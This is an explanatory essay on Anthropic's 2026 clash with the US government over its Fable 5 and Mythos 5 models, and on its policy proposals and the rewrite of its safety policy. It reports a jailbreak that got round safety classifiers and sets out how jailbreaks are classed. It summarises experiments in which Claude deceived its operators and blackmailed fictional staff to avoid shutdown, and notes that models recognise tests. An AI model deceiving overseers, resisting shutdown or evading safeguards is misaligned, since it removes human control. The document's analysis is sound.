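# How Anthropic, the AI company that warned most about AI, had its own models restricted by the US government in June 2026

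## The Next Web's account and the background to it

On 12 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic shut off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer, three days after releasing them. That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to the company that it now needed government approval before giving any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, access to either model. He warned of criminal and civil penalties, Fortune (2026) reported. The restriction took effect at once and covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologized to customers and said it believed the matter was a misunderstanding.

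Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

*Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, by Alina Maria Stan, published on the technology news site The Next Web on 16 June, describes the shutdown in the context of the company's previous six months. In January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 19,000-word essay on the danger AI poses to civilisation. In February the company dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the voluntary rules on catastrophic risk it first adopted in 2023. Days later the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that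 keeps a company's products out of military use and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In April Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos Preview, because of its skill at finding flaws in software, and gave it only to about 50 vetted partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June the company filed to list its shares, called for a coordinated slowdown among the leading AI companies, and released a version of the withheld model to the public, then had to switch that version off.

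Stan concludes from this that the crisis was "of its own making" and that being the safety-conscious company makes you a target of the state rather than protecting you from it. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic made its own crisis, different conduct would have avoided it, and the reader needs to know which conduct. If the government goes after companies because they are cautious, Anthropic should have been less cautious, but a reader would be unlikely to take that lesson from the passage about the weakened pledge. The conclusions could both be true if some piece of cautious conduct, most obviously the refusal to the Pentagon, brought on the June order. Stan's evidence for that is that the Pentagon signed deals with competitors who accepted fewer restrictions, but it was the Commerce Department that issued the order.

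A Business Insider article prompted The Next Web's timeline and supplied its framing, that the people best qualified to warn about advanced AI also stand to make trillions from it. Stan credits the same article with the closing thought that the hard part is settling who decides what counts as safe enough, and whether a company can decide it while also trying to win. When Stan's piece was published, Anthropic's staff were still negotiating in Washington and the shutdown was open-ended. It lasted two and a half weeks, after which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described a "fragile truce".

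### Anthropic and the case for building what it fears

Amodei and a group of colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It earns its money from Claude, its family of AI models. By June 2026 it was one of the most valuable private companies in the world. Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, put its valuation at $965 billion.

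Anthropic's founders think AI could do catastrophic harm, and they build it anyway. The company calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage that the user kouteiheika quoted on Hacker News. It assumes that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part. If so, abstaining would only leave the front of the field to developers who care less about safety. Amodei has also long argued that researchers cannot learn to make the most powerful models safe without having such models to experiment on.

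The argument depends nearly entirely on the premise that AI is coming "regardless". If a company speeds up the race by entering it, then AI is not coming regardless, or at least not on the same schedule, and the company is partly responsible for the pace. Another objection applies even if the premise is true. kouteiheika replied to the passage that the real risk is a technology kept behind closed doors, in the hands of the rich and powerful. On that view, even a careful company contributes to the problem when it decides who may use its best model.

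### Frontier models, jailbreaks and classifiers

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both frontier models in June 2026, meaning they were at or near the highest level of AI capability at the time. They shared the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to approved partners, mostly people who defend computer systems.

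The most important of those safeguards were safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the requests to a model and its answers, and block what they flag as dangerous. When a classifier flagged a Fable 5 request as involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, so they would sometimes flag harmless requests, and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

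A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the classifiers block only as a precaution, and that is very unlikely to do harm.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity would have given any Fable 5 user something close to Mythos 5, while a minor one would have given them very little. Much of the argument between Anthropic and the government was about how serious one bypass was. Anthropic called it potentially narrow on 12 June and minor by the end of the month. Fortune reported that administration officials believed it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

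### The officials

Lutnick's Commerce Department administers the export controls that the government used against the two models. Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were on calls with Amodei on 12 June, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. In April, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) had reported that Wiles planned to meet Amodei about Mythos.

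Eight months before the shutdown, David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar, argued that Anthropic's talk of safety risked steering regulation in favour of established companies, according to Let's Get Spatial's *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown*. On 13 June he posted his own version of events on X. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had a separate quarrel with Anthropic over its limits on military use of Claude.

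### The sequence of events

Two of The Next Web's dates are a day late, though neither error matters much. Amodei's post announcing *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is time-stamped 26 January, not 27 January. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the paper behind the call for a slowdown, came out on 4 June, not 5 June.

Stan's closing passage makes a more important error about the order of events in June. Stan writes that Anthropic released a version of its most powerful model four days before filing to list its shares, which could suggest that the company rushed out a risky product to impress investors. Stan's own timeline contradicts this order, and Anthropic (2026) announced the filing on 1 June, eight days before the release. The release therefore cannot have been a preparation for the filing, though Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive, since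 a company preparing to list has good reason to show off a strong product.

The most serious error concerns the cause of the order. The Next Web traces the government's concern to a jailbreak published on X on 10 June, which Kuware's *Why Was Anthropic's Fable Killed in Just 72 Hours?* attributes to a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator. But two days before Stan's piece appeared, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) had already pointed to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and to worries about unauthorised Chinese access. Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so it had a great deal to lose from the shutdown that its complaint set off.

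The rest of the timeline is accurate. Anthropic (2026) published the rewritten safety policy on 24 February, and Fortune covered the restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Stan gives. The corrected sequence is as follows.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei |
| 24 February | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its RSP | Anthropic |
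| Days later | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk | The Next Web |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for chosen partners only | Fortune |
| 17 April | News breaks that the White House chief of staff will meet Amodei about Mythos | Boak and O'Brien |
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially submits draft papers for a share listing | Anthropic |
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on advanced AI, with a voluntary scheme for government access before release | Anthropic |
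| 4 June | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* | Tom's Hardware |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 10 June | Amodei publishes an essay on the slowness of AI policy | The Next Web |
| 10 June | Pliny the Liberator announces a jailbreak of Fable 5 | Kuware |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order arrives at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time; Anthropic disables both models | Anthropic |
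| 26 June | The Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on both models | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide | Anthropic |

### Three contradictions in one paradox

Stan calls the sequence of events a paradox, but the word covers three complaints about Anthropic that have different answers. Two of them would apply even if Lutnick had never sent his letter.

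The oldest complaint about Anthropic is that it warns about a technology while building it. The company's reply is the calculated bet, which is logically sound if its premise is true. That leaves a suspicion about motive, and Amodei and the critics disagree about whether AI companies have a financial incentive to play down the risks or to raise alarm. In the January essay Amodei wrote that there are "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made from AI, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presents as a reason for AI companies to play the risks down. He made the same case in a February podcast interview, saying that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest", as Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. Sceptics think the incentive is to raise alarm. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving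 itself. Critics aren't convinced*, such pronouncements can look to them like a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. The events of 2026 give each side some support. A reputation for making dangerous models did not help Anthropic on 12 June, but it did not put investors off either. When the shares began trading on 19 November, the company's market value reached $2 trillion, Fortune reported.

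Another charge is that Anthropic loosened its own rules while telling everyone else to worry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original RSP committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended dropping that pledge, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* bases its case against the company on dates alone. Anthropic had a binding commitment when investors valued it at $183 billion but had dropped it by the time they valued it at $380 billion, and its call to slow down came three days after it filed to go public. The article explicitly avoids guessing at intentions, rightly, because the dates cannot show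 that the rising valuation caused Anthropic to drop the commitment.

This second complaint probably damages Anthropic more than the first, because it weakens the company's answer to the first. Under the calculated bet, Anthropic's greater caution justifies its place at the frontier. If the company gives up that caution whenever competitors speed up, there is less reason to prefer Anthropic to anyone else there. How much less depends on what the old promise would have required in practice, especially whether it would have stopped the release of Fable 5.

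Only the remaining complaint is about the order itself. It is that Anthropic asked for regulation and then objected when it came. Stan describes Anthropic as a company that called for a coordinated pause and got an uncoordinated one. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to The AI Daily Brief, the White House says the order was a last resort after officials had spent hours asking the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic can consistently want the government to hold a power and object to the way it uses it. But any company that has just lost its main product could come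 up with a principled objection to the procedure, so the credibility of Anthropic's objection depends largely on what it had asked governments to do before 12 June, when it had nothing to lose by being specific.

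## What Anthropic warned of and what it asked governments to do

Until June 2026 Anthropic asked governments for fairly little. In January Amodei wanted laws that make AI companies disclose their safety practices, and tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. He did not ask for the government to have the power to stop a release until 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter. By the autumn Anthropic was showing Congress a draft bill with a much narrower version of that power.

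### The January essay

*The Adolescence of Technology* is about "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could arrive within one or two years, though it might take considerably longer. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about if such a country, with a population of 50 million, appeared around 2027, and sorts the worries into five classes.

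He starts with the risks from the country's own intentions, which he calls autonomy risks. He rejects the view that AI trained to obey will simply obey, citing experiments on Anthropic's own models. Claude deceived and undermined its operators after researchers gave it training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and in another test it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. He also rejects the opposite view, that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei thinks this mistakes a "vague conceptual argument" for proof, since real models seem to pick up a jumble of humanlike personas from their training text rather than pursue a single goal. He makes a weaker claim that is harder to refute, which is that models behave in strange, unpredicted ways, some of these behaviours will be both persistent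 and destructive, and more capable models will do more damage with them. Testing before release may miss the problem because a model can recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did.

The next worry is that individuals will use AI to kill on a large scale. Most people who want to kill strangers at random lack the skill to make a biological weapon, and those who have it usually also have a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. AI could supply the missing skill by guiding someone through the work step by step over weeks or months. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Amodei raises the objection that disturbed people may not have the patience for such a project, or may not want to catch the disease themselves. He accepts that this could hold for a while, but thinks it is flimsy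 protection because it would take only one person willing to carry out an attack.

Amodei's essay briefly discusses cyberattacks. He expected AI-led attacks to become a serious threat, but ranked them below biological ones because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up. But ten weeks after the essay, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding software flaws, and cyber capabilities were also what alarmed officials in June.

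Amodei is probably more worried about large organisations using AI to seize power than about lone killers. He thinks they could do this through autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic planning. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies, including his own. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people entirely illegitimate.

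The last two classes are economic disruption and indirect effects. Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Earlier machines left people other work to move into, but he doubts that AI will. He argues that it is improving quickly at most kinds of mental work at once, and that developers soon fix the weaknesses that would have left work for people. Indirect effects are a catch-all class that includes radical changes to human biology and the loss of a sense of purpose.

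Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found Amodei's remedies more worth reading than his warnings. The remedies are certainly more surprising, because Amodei asks governments for so little given the size of the danger. He wants them to intervene "as surgically as possible", starting with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make large developers publish how they test for and manage risk. He wants some law because safety costs money. The classifiers that block bioweapons requests account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models, and a competitor can save that money by leaving them out. But he doesn't want strong rules before there is strong evidence, partly because he had learned from Anthropic's own voluntary policy how easily rules for a fast-moving technology can target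 the wrong things.

He is bolder about chips, and writes that refusing to sell chips and chip-making tools to China is perhaps the most important single action available. He proposes this instead of a slowdown, which he calls "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. Depriving those countries of chips for a few years, he argues, would give the democracies a lead, and they could use some of it to build more carefully.

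Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in his response, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that Amodei's essay understates the danger. He still thought it good in many respects and came away with a slightly better opinion of Anthropic. Two arguments support his objection. The first is that if more power makes almost any ambitious goal easier to reach, it does so whatever personality Claude has. The second is that an AI capable enough to be really useful may well act on that fact. Amodei can answer that current models do a great deal of useful work without scheming for power, and that his weaker claim already justifies spending heavily on safety.

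The other argument is about standards of proof, and I think it weakens the essay more. Amodei faults the pessimists for treating an argument about incentives as proof, but his own case that nobody can slow AI down is also an argument about incentives, and he hardly hedges it.

### A slowdown that others would have to join

By 4 June Anthropic had softened its position on slowing down. That day it published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper discusses recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

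The evidence is that AI has taken over one part of AI research after another. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company concedes that this overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also gives each new model a small AI training program and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

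Another experiment gave Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

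People are still better than Claude at choosing what to work on, and the evidence that Claude is catching up there is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This sample favors the models because it consists of human mistakes. Anthropic also reports that in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Its figures are strong evidence that AI speeds up engineering, but AI that directs its own research is still a forecast.

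Anthropic concluded that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It set demanding conditions:

- Several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would need a way to verify that the others had really stopped.
- They would have to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

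Verification is the hardest of these. A company can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and whoever cheats could take the lead. Arms control treaties have dealt with similar problems, but the inspections and the trust behind them took decades to build. If a working system existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause, provided other frontier developers verifiably did so too.

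Anthropic would not pause first. It wrote that a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would only change which lab was in front. That is probably right if rivals are close behind and would ignore the example. Anthropic wanted people to develop the means to pause, and offered research and meetings towards that, but it did not call for a pause. This difference matters for the argument with The Next Web, because Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, and Stan wrote that it had called for a coordinated one. In January Amodei had said a slowdown could not work, partly because there was no mechanism to enforce it, and Anthropic was now proposing to help build one.

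The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and doubts that the race can slow down. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard raised an objection that doesn't involve a treaty. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model "should ensure your org can't use it". This is milder than a unilateral pause, since the company could keep selling the model and would only stop using it to build the next one, though Anthropic could argue that it amounts to the same thing. Willison also drew attention to new measures in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that make Claude less effective at helping to develop frontier models. Those measures slow down customers who want to compete with Anthropic, whereas Howard's proposal would restrict Anthropic's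 own use of its model.

AI companies that discuss slowing down together also face a legal risk under antitrust law. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Public support falls some way short of an agreement, but a pause that each company joins only if its rivals do looks much more like one than a pause by a single company does. The coordinated slowdown that Anthropic considers worthwhile is therefore the most exposed to antitrust law.

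### The power to block a release

Six days after the slowdown paper, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he asked for binding regulation. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. Mythos Preview had changed that, he argued, by showing what frontier models could do to computer security. This was consistent with his position in January that stronger evidence should bring stronger rules.

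Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Developers would have to let a qualified third party test models above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter" its deployment. Amodei wanted this power limited to the four risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

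The phrase "block or deter" covers a lot of ground, since a fine deters a release without blocking it. The details are in the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Under one approach it sets out, a government agency could act when it found any of four violations:

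- The developer has not completed and published the required safety reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, forbid the developer to deploy further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also listed limits on the agency's power, which lawmakers could combine as they chose. They could require the agency to go to court for any remedy, with temporary measures available when a catastrophe was imminent. They could forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. They could also give developers a fast route to judicial review and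 require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

The order of 12 June followed almost none of this. Lutnick acted by letter, with no published evaluation and no court involved. Anthropic's complaint about the procedure that evening matched principles it had put in writing two days before the order. Under the framework, the agency would still have had grounds to act against Fable 5, perhaps at once, if an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the classifiers.

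Officials could also fairly answer that the procedure Anthropic wanted did not exist. Congress had not passed the necessary law, so an official who believed on 12 June that the danger was urgent could not have used it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* discusses Amodei's essay alongside the events that followed it.

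### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". The bill and the framework differ considerably on the power to block a model. Under the bill, a federal judge, not an agency, would have the power to halt one, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

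| | June framework | October draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
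| Who can halt a model | An agency, or a court at its request | A federal judge |
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; licensing and pooled funding suggested | Registered with the Commerce Department; the developer may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting |

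Some of this is less of a retreat than it looks. The $1 billion and 50-person thresholds resemble California's, and the framework had already recommended California's definition of catastrophic risk. Going through a court was one of the options in June.

The important change is that the draft requires harm to be "imminent". Under the June framework, an imminent catastrophe was a reason for the agency to move faster, but the agency could act without one. If a developer refused to give its evaluator proper access, the agency could forbid that company's next release until it cooperated. Under the draft, the government would first have to show that mass harm was imminent, which is very hard to do for a model that no outsider has properly examined. The draft also removes automated AI research from the grounds for blocking a release, four months after Anthropic devoted a whole paper to it.

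*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and said it arguably makes blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. That depends on whether the new procedure would replace the government's existing powers or add to them. If it replaced them, Lutnick could not have restricted Anthropic's models as he did in June, and Anthropic would have an obvious interest in that.

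Anthropic defended the draft as a starting point. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said staff had translated the framework into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see what it would look like, and that the draft left out things the company would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when you circulate a bill, people assume it is what you are asking for. Stanciuc reports that the company agreed to rewrite part of the bill after the backlash.

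Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. Lawmakers usually weaken a bill as they negotiate, so a company that wanted the powers in Amodei's essay had little reason to leave most of them out of its own first draft. Anthropic can still fairly describe the draft as one way to start, since the framework said that policymakers could begin with lighter regulation.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The draft is also relevant to David Sacks's October 2025 accusation that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture, using fear-mongering to get the public to demand rules that it could afford to follow but smaller rivals could not. When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios predicted that they would bring more accusations of this kind.

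Anthropic's best reply is that SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which it supported, exempt companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, as Amodei pointed out in a note to the January essay. The June framework has high thresholds too. This largely answers the complaint made on behalf of start-ups. It is less convincing for a well-funded challenger that spends over $1 billion a year on research before it has much revenue, because the framework would cover that company and Anthropic could more easily bear the cost of compliance. Whatever their value for security, chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

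The October draft asks so little of anyone that it fits better with a more traditional kind of regulatory capture, in which an industry writes lenient rules for itself, than with a plan to burden rivals with regulation. Hashim comes close to saying this when he writes that the bill reads like business interests winning out over safety concerns. Sacks and the safety advocates both accuse Anthropic of self-interest, but Sacks worried about overly strict rules, while the advocates think the draft is too lenient.

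A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. Eight months after Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, the administration restricted two of the company's models over their cyber capabilities.

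## The February rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards that each would require. The pledge to pause applied if the safeguards for the next threshold weren't ready in time. Semafor described this as a "binary trigger".

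Anthropic called the packages of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, includes classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-4 was meant to protect the weights even from hackers working for a state, though Anthropic never clearly defined it.

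The promise to stop had an exception. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rival scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 the company widened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic also pressed the US government to regulate. GovAI concluded that all the old commitments had therefore been conditional in principle, but that Anthropic had let people think the pause was binding.

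By early 2026 Anthropic's models were getting close to one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the rewritten policy dropped the threshold. The timing looks worse than it was, because crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and it had already published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as a precaution. The higher thresholds were more demanding, as they required protection against state-backed thieves.

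Anthropic published the rewrite the same week the Pentagon was pressing the company over military use of Claude. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year.

### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do. It will argue for the industry-wide measures, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

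| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significant help for expert teams to make novel weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can resist a state |
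| AI systems with enough access to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe likelier | Describe the systems, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in sensitive fields, including AI itself | Ambitious security research, AI analysis of logs from all critical development work, alignment assessments, stronger internal testing for jailbreaks | A strong argument covering state-backed users, dangerous goals in the models, and malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive |

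Anthropic's own plan is close to the industry standard for the simpler weapons, and the company expects to meet the standard in full on sabotage. The gap is widest for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that developers show they can contain the danger but itself promises a set of activities that may or may not contain it. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, but the company did drop its promise to have stronger ones ready in time.

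Public goals replace part of the old threat to stop. Anthropic publishes them in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports whether it meets them, but says they are not hard commitments. One goal, set in February with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. This is some evidence that a public goal can get work done without a threat attached, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

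Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If its justification relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide.

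Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers Mythos 5, shows how detailed these documents can be. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

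The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to criticise it, as long as they keep confidential information secret. Anthropic has also sought reviews voluntarily, on terms that gave reviewers less freedom. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR expected different terms in future.

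METR had far more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the reviewers' main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the risk that Anthropic's own policy treats as the most far-reaching.

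### When Anthropic would still delay

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic would delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
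- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the situation that Anthropic says it fears most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The first doesn't apply if any competitor is close, and the second doesn't apply if any competitor is reckless. Uncertainty also makes it easier for Anthropic to carry on, because each promise depends on evidence about other companies' unreleased models and safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions hold.

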